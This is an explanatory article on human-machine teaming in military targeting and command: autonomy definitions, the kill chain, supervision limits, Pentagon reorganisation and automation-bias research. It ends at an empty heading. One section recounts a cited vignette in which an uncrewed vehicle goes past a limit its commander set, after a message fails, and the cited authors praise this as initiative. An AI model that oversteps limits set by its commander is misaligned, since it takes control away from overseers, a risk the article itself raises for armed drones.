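# Human-machine teaming in military command and training: what people still do as weapons take on functions

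## What does a weapon take over, and what stays with people?

Human-machine teaming means dividing a military task between people and systems that can act without step-by-step instruction. The system may be a drone that searches an area on its own, a missile battery that fires at incoming rockets, or a headquarters program that scans satellite images and lists possible targets. Automatic air defences have been in service for decades. The headquarters software is newer and has spread fast. By March 2026, the US military used one such program, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

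Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) define a team more narrowly in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a guide for British and American policymakers. They count a human and a machine as a team only if a feedback loop between them "changes the behaviour of both". In their example, a crew sends an uncrewed aircraft into contested airspace. The crew's rules of engagement limit what the aircraft may do, the aircraft classifies targets without further prompting, and the crew changes its plans based on the result. A howitzer is only a tool under this definition, because gunners know what it will do and it produces no information that they must take into account. Full autonomy also falls outside the definition, because people have no role after design and launch.

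The argument for teaming rests on comparative advantage. People do better at tasks that depend on context, while machines do better at tasks that need speed, precision, repetition or large volumes of data. Kaushal and colleagues therefore advise militaries to delegate as much as possible to machines and to move people to tasks at the limit of what machines can do. This is sensible advice about efficiency, but that limit moves whenever the software improves, and there may be tasks that people should keep for reasons other than being better at them.

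*From Tools to Teammates*, a study for the Australian Army (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell 2021), defines autonomy as "the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input". It separates autonomy in motion (robots) from autonomy at rest (software that processes information). Public debate has mostly been about robots, but much of what follows concerns autonomy at rest.

### The targeting cycle

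Armed forces break an attack into a sequence of functions, which soldiers often call the kill chain: find, fix, track, select, engage and assess. The time available varies widely. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes to Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* shows that its doctrine distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting, which roughly means attacks that planners prepare in advance and attacks on targets that turn up too late to be in the plan.

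Finding means noticing something that might be a target. People do this by watching video, listening to intercepted radio and reading reports, but there is far more material than they can get through. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his analysts were "leaving a lot of information on the floor". Image-recognition software can go through nearly all of the video and flag whatever resembles the objects in its training data.

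Fixing a target means identifying it and locating it precisely enough to hit. An analyst does this by comparing sources. Software can merge radar, imagery and signals into a single position and attach a label, often with a confidence score. The label describes an object, such as a truck, but whether the truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what, which may not be visible from above.

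Tracking means following the target as it moves. It is tedious, and people's attention lapses. Machines are good at it, though a tracker can switch to the wrong car when two cross paths.

Selecting means deciding which objects to attack, in what order and with which weapons. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* lists the people involved as analysts who verify the intelligence, lawyers who review the strike and commanders who make the final decision. The US Joint Chiefs' 2016 manual on target development warns in bold type that careless work at this stage can damage the country's strategy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*. Software can now rank possible targets and match weapons to them. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting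 decisions* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a US defence official described how staff might feed a target list into a generative AI system and get a recommendation on what to strike first, which people would then vet.

Engaging covers the weapon's release and its flight to the target. A person can pull the trigger and steer, and with some weapons can call off the attack until shortly before impact. A machine can time the shot, guide the last seconds of flight or, in an autonomous weapon, release the force on its own.

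Assessing means finding out what the strike hit, whether the target needs to be struck again and who else was harmed. Software can detect that a building has collapsed by comparing images from before and after, but people have to find out who was inside, often on the ground and weeks later.

The clearest evidence of how much labour the machines save is a figure about Maven that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) repeat in *Beyond Targeting*. Using Maven, a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The figure compares a demonstration with a war, and it measures only output, so it doesn't show how many of the 2,000 were catching mistakes.

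### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition depends only on those two functions, and the working characterisation in the UN talks uses much the same pair. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person picks what it hits.

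Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. They are still autonomous because they need no approval to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, not any tank of a given model. Almost everything else may be automatic, including finding and identifying possible targets, prioritizing them, timing the shot and homing in.

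These definitions use the directive's January 2023 wording, which may have changed already or may change soon. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. An essay on the law and policy site Just Security, published during those 90 days, described the update as still pending.

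A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, targets or plans, leaving the formal decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) separates decision support from physical control, such as guiding a missile onto its target or steering a swarm of drones, where no person uses the output to make a decision. It sorts the proposed uses of decision support into awareness (mapping friendly and enemy forces), planning and execution (choosing artillery targets, planning resupply) and prediction (forecasting the outcome of a battle). Vendors mix these functions freely. Some early products built on large language models promised to identify enemy units, draft plans and also send commands straight to an uncrewed vehicle, which goes beyond decision support.

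Whether a system is labeled an autonomous weapon affects the approval it needs. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. With a few exceptions, autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. On an ordinary reading of the directive, a program that only recommends targets needs neither approval.

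### When software picks the target and a person presses the button

Suppose a program picks one vehicle out of a thousand, and an officer has a minute and a half to approve the strike. The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets". In the everyday sense of the word, the program did the identifying. But the officer kept control over the decision to select, and for a semi-autonomous weapon that is enough. Remove the officer's approval, let the program trigger the launch, and the same software with the same data and the same missile becomes an autonomous weapon system. So the category depends on one human act, and the definition is silent on what the officer has to know when performing it. (A separate clause does require that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment".)

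*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and times the strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring targeting programs under rules written for weapons. It would also require a new boundary between software that counts as part of the weapon and software that doesn't, because a program that only sorts photographs also feeds the target list.

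The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous is no clearer for explosive weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as supervised by an operator, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. The drones are run as semi-autonomous weapons by design and procedure, and changing the procedure would be enough to make them autonomous.

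The same essay gives a harder case, a drone swarm launched at a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander selected a formation that no longer exists, and the directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one.

Software is taking on more of the work of selecting targets. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to wider use of AI in designating targets, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built on software agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Just Security finds it unclear where such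 agents would fall among the Pentagon's categories.

### Command, control and the loop

Armies were delegating lethal decisions long before they had computers, and they have terms for it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on Australian doctrine, in which command has five elements: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns how units carry out orders. A colonel exercises command when deciding that a bridge must stay open and accepting accountability for the losses, and control when checking that the companies are in position and moving one that is not.

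Under mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, its desired end state, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. The approach goes back to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. For example, a captain ordered to keep the enemy off a bridge until a supply column has crossed, rather than to hold a hill until noon, may leave the hill for a better position and may withdraw before noon if the column has crossed.

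Activating an autonomous weapon is only a little like giving a captain an order under mission command. Somebody sets a type of target, an area and a time limit, and the weapon does the rest. But the captain knows the purpose of the order, while the weapon has only the limits that somebody entered. It will go on attacking after the reason for those limits has gone, unless somebody foresaw the case. Hepworth and colleagues favour extending the language of command to machines, but when they ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, even they answer "Yes and No" for several of them.

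Another set of terms describes a person's role in a single engagement. With a person in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until that person approves. With a person on the loop, the weapon can fire without approval, but an operator watches and "can override the robots' actions", according to a definition quoted in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026). With people out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires "without any human input or interaction". That last phrase applies only after activation, since people built the weapon, loaded it and sent it out. Russia's V2U, a drone that can reportedly choose and attack targets without a radio link, may be a recent example of an out-of-the-loop weapon.

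Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones. The terms are easy to confuse because the Pentagon defines a weapon with a person on the loop as autonomous. "On the loop" also doesn't specify how long the operator has to intervene, which could be four seconds or four minutes.

### Four stages instead of one scale

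In 2000, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that automation can take over four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can be automated a little or a lot, independently of the others, so these systems can't all be ranked on a single scale from "manual" to "fully autonomous". Soldiers know a similar breakdown as "observe, orient, decide, act", which Probasco and colleagues use to describe what commanders do.

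Sheridan had earlier helped devise a ten-step scale of automation. At step four the computer suggests one option. At five it carries out that option if the person approves, at six it gives the person a limited time to veto it first, and at ten it acts and ignores the person. Steps five and six roughly correspond to "in the loop" and "on the loop". The loop terms therefore describe how automated the deciding stage is, but leave out the two stages before it.

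A single scale of autonomy can rank systems correctly by whether people approve their attacks, but mislead about how much analysis they automate. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, sits near the top because it detects enemy radar transmitters and dives on them without anyone approving the attack. Yet its analysis is crude, since it only checks whether a signal matches a known type of radar. Maven sits near the bottom because people approve the strikes, but it picks out what matters from a mass of mixed intelligence, which used to take trained people long hours.

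The table compares typical versions of three systems. The first is a battery that defends a base against missiles while a crew watches. The second is a loitering munition like the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. The third is a program like Maven, used in a headquarters.

| Function | Stage | Air-defence battery in automatic mode | Loitering munition | Target-recommending system |
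|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set target type, area and time | Before activation | Person | Person | Person |
| Find | Acquiring | Machine | Machine | Machine, with analysts |
| Fix | Analysing | Machine | Machine | Machine; analysts check |
| Track | Acquiring and analysing | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Deciding | Machine; crew can veto | Machine | Machine proposes; person approves |
| Engage | Acting | Machine; crew can stop it | Machine | Person orders; a separate weapon strikes |
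| Assess | Acquiring and analysing | Machine, then crew | Person, afterwards | Person, with machine help |

The cells would differ for other models. Operators of early versions of the American Switchblade 600, also a loitering munition, did most of the piloting and gave up control only for the final dive, so the "select" cell would read "person".

The number of cells marked "machine" is a poor guide to how dangerous a weapon is. The battery has many, yet the directive exempts it from senior review if an operator supervises it and it fires at objects, not people, to stop attacks too fast or too numerous for a crew to handle one by one. A descending missile is also easier to classify than a man in a pickup truck, but errors still happen. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

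The person at "select" works from the output of the three rows above, although the right-hand column appears to leave the most to people. That appearance fits Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance from March 2026, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". But approval is a decision only if the person has some basis for refusing, and here most of that basis comes from the same software. This is the main complaint about Lavender, the Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

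Who is responsible is a separate question. Global Security Review gives the usual answer, that human beings "remain responsible for the outcome". But the table has people in several places, and this answer does not specify whether responsibility falls on the officer who approved the strike, whoever set the limits, or the engineers and testers, who are not in the table.

At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An essay in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, describes a commander in that position, who has ninety seconds to act and is answerable for recommendations that the commander "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit".

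## How does a commander's job change?

A commander who has ninety seconds to judge a recommendation can ease some of the time pressure by deciding more beforehand. The commander decides the operation's purpose, where the force may attack, what it must leave alone and how much risk is acceptable. After that, the job is to supervise and to step in when events no longer match the plan.

Suppose the task is to stop trucks from reaching the front at night. With piloted drones, someone reports each truck and someone orders each strike. If the drones search and attack on their own, nobody orders individual strikes, and the commander does most of the work in the hours before launch, drawing the search area, choosing the type of target, setting a time when attacks must stop and marking the places that are off limits. During the attack, the commander watches for anything the settings don't cover, such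 as a column of ambulances turning onto the road.

Mistakes can also repeat. A wrong order about one truck harms the people in and around it, but a search area drawn two kilometres too wide can produce the same wrong attack several times before anybody notices.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want the rules for military AI to reflect this change. They criticize "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon's use to be accountable for its effects. They interpret the standard as tying a person to the machine's individual actions, so that the operator must be able to see what the machine is doing and intervene, though not necessarily steer it. They think this fails in war, because an enemy can jam the radio link needed to intervene, and because a machine that has to wait for a person loses the speed that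 justified buying it. They add that armies assign responsibility through command anyway.

Their replacement is meaningful human command, a relationship in which the machine "operates autonomously within the bounds of the human commander's intent". The commander keeps authority over what the force must achieve and why, and the machine works out how. The term comes from a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, who had in mind something like the advance directives patients leave for their doctors, with well-bounded actions set down ahead of time. The newer version is looser, and a machine that receives a task can even split it and pass the parts to other machines.

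The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional evacuation. A loitering munition hits an armoured vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out rescue by air, so the commander uses an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers a fast route over open ground, a slow but well-hidden one through steep terrain, and a compromise under tree cover. The commander chooses the route under the trees and gives a spoken order to put concealment before speed, report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and report with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey.

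On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2–3%, still within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the field hospital.

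In taking the detour, the vehicle went past a limit that the commander had set. Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, the mission-command term for acting independently in service of the commander's purpose. That seems right for an ambulance, but they also want the concept to apply to every military use of AI. If an armed drone behaved the same way, losing contact with its commander would give it more freedom to act. Designers could instead make weapons more restricted when they lose contact, but the vignette doesn't cover that case.

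Hepworth and colleagues then ask which principles of mission command a machine can meet. The "Yes and No" answers mentioned earlier come from Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army. The paper starts from Bunker's answers and changes four of the six to yes.

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Hepworth and colleagues, 2026 | Reason for the newer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
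| Mutual trust | No | No | The commander can have confidence in the machine, but the machine can't trust anyone |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | It can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent can serve as goals and constraints for its planning |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | These orders state a result and limits without prescribing a method |
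| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds | It can work out a detour that nobody programmed |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate and compare risks |

The new answers depend heavily on the vignette, in which the vehicle works as designed. That can explain what a "yes" means, but it isn't evidence that a real vehicle would justify that answer. Risk acceptance is the oddest entry, although both assessments agree on it. A program can calculate a one-in-twenty chance of losing the casualty, but the commander is the one who accepts that risk, because the commander has to answer for the result.

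### What a machine subordinate lacks

A captain who receives an order can understand why it matters, tell the colonel it is a bad one, and face a court martial afterwards. None of this is true of a machine, so it's fair to doubt whether giving it instructions counts as command.

Hepworth and colleagues concede the point about trust, but argue that one-way confidence may be enough if the machine has proved reliable within known limits and people can check what it does. In the vignette, months of training, evaluation and certification come before the order. That is a reasonable answer, though it means the commander depends on testers he or she may never have met.

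Their answer about intent is weaker. They think a machine can have a functional model of the mission without understanding it as a person does. But they call shared understanding between people and machines an open research challenge, and note that researchers have measured it only from the human side. They say the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", which is hard to reconcile with a plain "yes" in the table.

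They hold that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so people remain responsible. They would ensure accountability through the whole unit's controls and norms, and they criticise the older standard for relying entirely on one operator's ability to intervene. But courts-martial try individuals, and pointing to a chain of people does not settle which of them is to blame.

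In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, an essay for the defence site War on the Rocks, Nichols (2026) also argues that officers should treat AI agents as subordinates. The argument rests partly on Nichols's hobby of running dozens of agents on home computers. Nichols accepts that ordering an agent into a position does not make the agent answerable, and concludes that commanders must own every authority and every risk.

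Nichols also shows that machines have to be assessed differently from human subordinates. In test results from the evaluation group METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts. Yet it twice got a ten-second task wrong, although a model from three years earlier had managed it. An officer who has seen a lieutenant handle a hard job can usually assume that the lieutenant can handle easy ones. That assumption doesn't hold for a machine, so a commander has to base its limits on its record at the particular task.

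Hepworth and colleagues describe a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function, the score that its software is built to maximise. Soldiers would naturally conclude that it liked the sergeant. They also propose giving robots the equivalent of a rank, to show what each is fit to do. Using the vocabulary of command in this way may make it harder to remember that a robot's behaviour comes from its software.

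### How many platforms can one person supervise?

Supervision takes attention, and one person has a limited amount of it. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Brigham Young University computer scientists Olsen and Goodrich, proposed a simple way to estimate the limit, called fan-out. The estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to deal with it.

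Each robot takes up a share of the operator's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Dividing the operator's whole time by that share gives the number of robots:

number = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can go unattended for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, one person can run 9/1 + 1 = 10 of them, because the operator can spend a minute on each of the other nine before the first needs attention again. If each visit involves a decision to kill and takes 3 minutes, the number falls to 9/3 + 1 = 4. A robot that someone has to steer constantly has a neglect time (the time it can go unattended) close to zero, so one person can run only one.

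These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest an awkward incentive to shorten lethal decisions. An officer who needs 3 minutes for each decision can't supervise ten drones until drones can go unattended for 27 minutes. Cutting each decision to one minute would let the officer supervise ten now, at no extra cost.

The formula also overestimates how many drones one operator can handle, because it uses averages and real drones don't take turns. If two of the ten find a target at the same time, one has to wait, and in the meantime the target may leave or a bus may pull up beside it. The operator also needs time to work out what has happened since last checking on a drone. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, included such delays in a simulation, the predicted number of aircraft fell by up to 67%. The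 main cause was loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on. Even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. Those cuts would reduce the ten drones above to about three and six, respectively.

Olsen and Goodrich knew that their estimate was an upper limit. They pointed out that operators have to remember the state of every robot, so each interaction gets harder as the number of robots grows. They also found that neglect time depends partly on the operator, since people who distrust a robot return to it sooner. Goodrich later helped to revise the model in *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the fewer robots one person can run. In the study, the two most common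 earlier models both overestimated this number.

The word "acceptably" raises a further difficulty for armed platforms. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can be closing quickly on its goal while driving into a dead end. Similarly, a drone can keep following its truck perfectly after the driver has stopped to pick up a family. Judged only by its tracking, the drone needs no attention, even though a strike could now harm the family.

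OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon research agency DARPA, tried having one person manage a hundred robots in field exercises. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can. The swarm commanders completed their missions, although their estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. According to Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds*, a commander picked a "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football, rather than handling the vehicles one at a time.

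In the formula's terms, the commander was interacting with a few groups rather than a hundred machines. A commander handling a hundred drones separately, each able to run alone for 9 minutes, would have about five and a half seconds per visit. That may be enough to confirm that a drone is flying. The exercises took place in mock towns, where nobody had to decide whether a real person was a lawful target, so they are evidence about moving and coordinating robots but don't show that one person could make a hundred lethal decisions.

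### Decisions pushed down or drawn up

If machines take over much of the execution of an operation, someone still has to set its purpose and limits. People disagree about whether that will be a captain near the front or a general far behind it.

In *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, Simonetti and Tripodi (2020) predict that decisions will move up to the general, or even a politician, while machines speed up observing, orienting and acting. Mission command developed when a headquarters could not see the battle and had to trust the officer on the spot. Networks remove that need, and a commander who can see and talk to almost every unit may start directing units' moves instead of guiding their officers. Simonetti and Tripodi also worry that leaders with an "oracle" at hand will bypass their experienced staff.

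Historical examples suggest that technology has made it easier for senior commanders to control units in detail from afar. In 1940 Germany's 7th Panzer Division had wide freedom in France, partly because the technology of the time did not allow such control. When the US 1st Marine Division advanced into Iraq in 2003, the whole chain of command followed its movements, because higher headquarters "wanted to know where Land Component units were". The division kept its autonomy because its superiors allowed it to. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets for operations that a squad or platoon carried out.

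These cases all predate the present generation of AI. The Iraq case shows that generals watched, not that they interfered. In Afghanistan, concern about casualties, including civilian ones, gave commanders a reason to keep approval at senior levels regardless of what they could see on their screens. The cases therefore support a narrower claim, that technology makes central control possible and leaders sometimes exercise it.

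Matei and Reed (2025) predict the opposite in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published in the US Army War College's journal. They argue that mission command has always depended on an uneven flow of information, with a lot of detail going up and short guidance coming down. AI can improve both halves by organising the mass of reports from the field, which they call condensation, and extracting the little that each commander needs, which they call distillation. For example, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander gets one message that the main supply route is out, with an alternative. Junior leaders can then act sooner and with less help from above.

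The claim about clutter has some support. Matei and Reed cite a review of research on information overload, which found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. They also cite an academic simulation at the US Military Academy, in which AI aids cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. But that result measures speed and doesn't show who made the decision. Their most vivid example, a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut who calls in a strike from a clean tactical display, is fictional, as they say in their first endnote.

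They acknowledge that the same visibility can tempt senior leaders to micromanage every tactical decision. Their scheme has another centralising feature, which they discuss less. Tactical teams see only a selection of the information, while higher headquarters can access all of it. Whoever sets the filter therefore shapes what the captain can decide. A captain who reads only "alternate route recommended" has less basis for disagreeing than one who has seen the 40 reports.

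The two predictions may both come true, because they concern different decisions. Decisions about execution can move down to a platoon or a machine while the authority to give permission moves up, as in Afghanistan. A general can join in when communications work, but when the enemy jams them, the people and machines at the front have to act on the instructions they already have. That need is the strongest practical argument for the kind of command that Hepworth and colleagues describe.

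### How forces are reorganising

Ukraine and Russia have had to organise for this while fighting each other. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024. Its units share a common digital picture through DELTA, which Matei and Reed say grew from a digital map into a cloud-based system for the whole military. DELTA's Avengers application detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, and its Vezha component handles drone footage that analysts use to classify what they find. In a NATO exercise in July 2024, DELTA worked with 15 command systems from 10 countries.

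Russia set up a specialised drone command to hunt artillery, logistics and resupply hubs behind the front. Marks, in an *Opening statement* to the US Senate Armed Services Committee, credited this with speeding up Russian attacks and said that organisation matters as much as the technology. Marks was arguing for a similar effort in the United States and gave no figures for the improvement. Russia has also been developing Svod, a system meant to merge satellite, drone and other reconnaissance into one picture for tactical commanders. Its performance at the front is hard to judge because most public information about it comes from Russian officials.

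The American counterpart is Maven, which began as a way to analyse drone video and is now a general command system. Matei and Reed repeat a published claim that searching satellite images for possible strikes once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. Maven also covers the steps after image analysis, from the decision through to the assessment after a strike. Every US combatant command now uses it, and NATO bought a version for its own operational headquarters in 2025. Maven gives a headquarters far from the fighting a detailed view of the front, so it could fit either prediction about who decides.

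The largest reorganisation is still mostly at the planning stage. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general or admiral, with some of the powers of a separate military service. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon wanted to triple its spending on autonomous warfare and had requested $74 billion for drones and defences against them. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the stated aim was to fix a purchasing system that could not keep up with the technology.

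*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an internal memo of 30 November that sets the command's timetable. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach an initial working capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, and if that doesn't come, the memo's signatories expect Hegseth to delegate existing powers. They describe the mission as integrating the forces and industry to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems in large numbers. That centralises buying and development but leaves open who will set the limits for a particular attack.

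The name "Autonomous Warfare Command" can cause confusion because U.S. Southern Command, a regional headquarters, already has a body with that name. Southern Command announced it in April, on the orders of General Francis Donovan (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

The US Army set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October 2026, largely by renaming an existing headquarters (Lawrence, 2026, *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command*). One of its first tasks is to develop autonomous units for the corps, a formation of several divisions. The plans include units for long-range fire, armoured reconnaissance and breaching obstacles. They also include helicopter crews who use drones' sensors to find targets over the horizon. The first soldiers in a new specialism, robotics technician integrator, graduated in October, and some will go to the experimental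 units.

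## Do people and machines decide better together?

Forces that build units around drones and targeting software expect officers to decide better with the software than without it. A team can meet that standard and still do worse than the software alone. Suppose analysts find 70 of 100 hidden missile launchers, software finds 85, and analysts using the software find 80. The analysts find ten more launchers with the software's help, but five fewer than the software finds without them. On accuracy alone, a team is worth having only if it does better than both the people alone and the software alone.

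*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "synergy" for a combination that outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone, and "augmentation" for one that outperforms the person alone. Testing for synergy requires measuring the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, and many studies test only for augmentation. That can be enough where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, and many people would put decisions to kill in that category. But a force that keeps a person in the decision for those reasons should still know how much accuracy it loses by doing so, if any.

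### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with participants who included doctors, students and paid online workers. They expressed every result in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. On average, human-machine teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the machine alone, whichever did better.

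The result depended heavily on who was better alone. The team beat both members, by 0.46, when the person was better, but trailed the machine by 0.54 when the machine was. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, as a commander does when approving a target.

In one task from the review, spotting fake hotel reviews, people using software did worse than the software alone. People alone were right 55% of the time, the software 73%, and people using the software 69%. If people and the software made their mistakes independently, then in 100 hotel reviews both would be right about 40 times and both wrong about 12 times. They would disagree on the other 48, and the software would be right in about 33 of those. Someone who always sided with the software would therefore get 73 right. To beat that score by sometimes overruling the software,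 a person would have to pick the right side in more than 33 of the 48 disagreements. The team score of 69 implies that people picked the right side in about 29.

In an experiment with the same design but a different task, classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the software alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the software. If so, human approval improves accuracy most on tasks where people still outperform the software, which are the tasks a force has least reason to automate.

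The effect of teaming also depended on the task. It was negative on average (−0.27) when teams had to choose from a fixed set of options. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the average was slightly positive (+0.19), but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Approving a strike is a choice between fixed options, while drafting a plan is closer to creating something.

Most of this evidence concerns older AI, so it could be out of date. In October 2026, the same three researchers checked whether the findings hold for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction,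 and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results follow the same pattern as the earlier review, and the two reviews have almost no papers in common.

The update adds the hopeful finding that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments with a fixed division of work, too few to draw a conclusion. The newer result is a correlation, and it may arise only because well-designed experiments are more likely to divide the work. But it fits the advice of Kaushal and colleagues to give machines the functions they do best, and it counts against having a person redo the machine's whole judgement at the end.

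### How automation bias works

A person who reviews a machine's output can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output without adequate checking, or to miss something because the machine didn't flag it. It begins when the output replaces the search for evidence. For example, an analyst who would once have studied the whole video now looks only at the boxes the software has drawn on it.

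An analyst who relies on software to spot targets in images can make two kinds of error. Suppose the software labels a crane truck as a missile launcher. The analyst glances at the picture, sees a long vehicle with something on its back, and confirms the label. Psychologists call this an error of commission, because the analyst acts on wrong advice. Now suppose the software misses a real launcher under netting in the corner of the picture. The analyst doesn't look there and the launcher goes unreported, which is an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to study because the analyst never visibly agrees to anything.

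Good software can make both errors more likely. Checking takes time, and it rarely finds a mistake when the software is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites that review and concludes that automation bias is mainly a problem of human factors and training. Better software also gives people fewer wrong answers to accept, so it doesn't necessarily cause more harm overall.

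The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice when there is good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after disregarding correct output from the ship's combat system. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a recent case of overreliance, in which a false AI-assisted intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

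### Friend or enemy aircraft?

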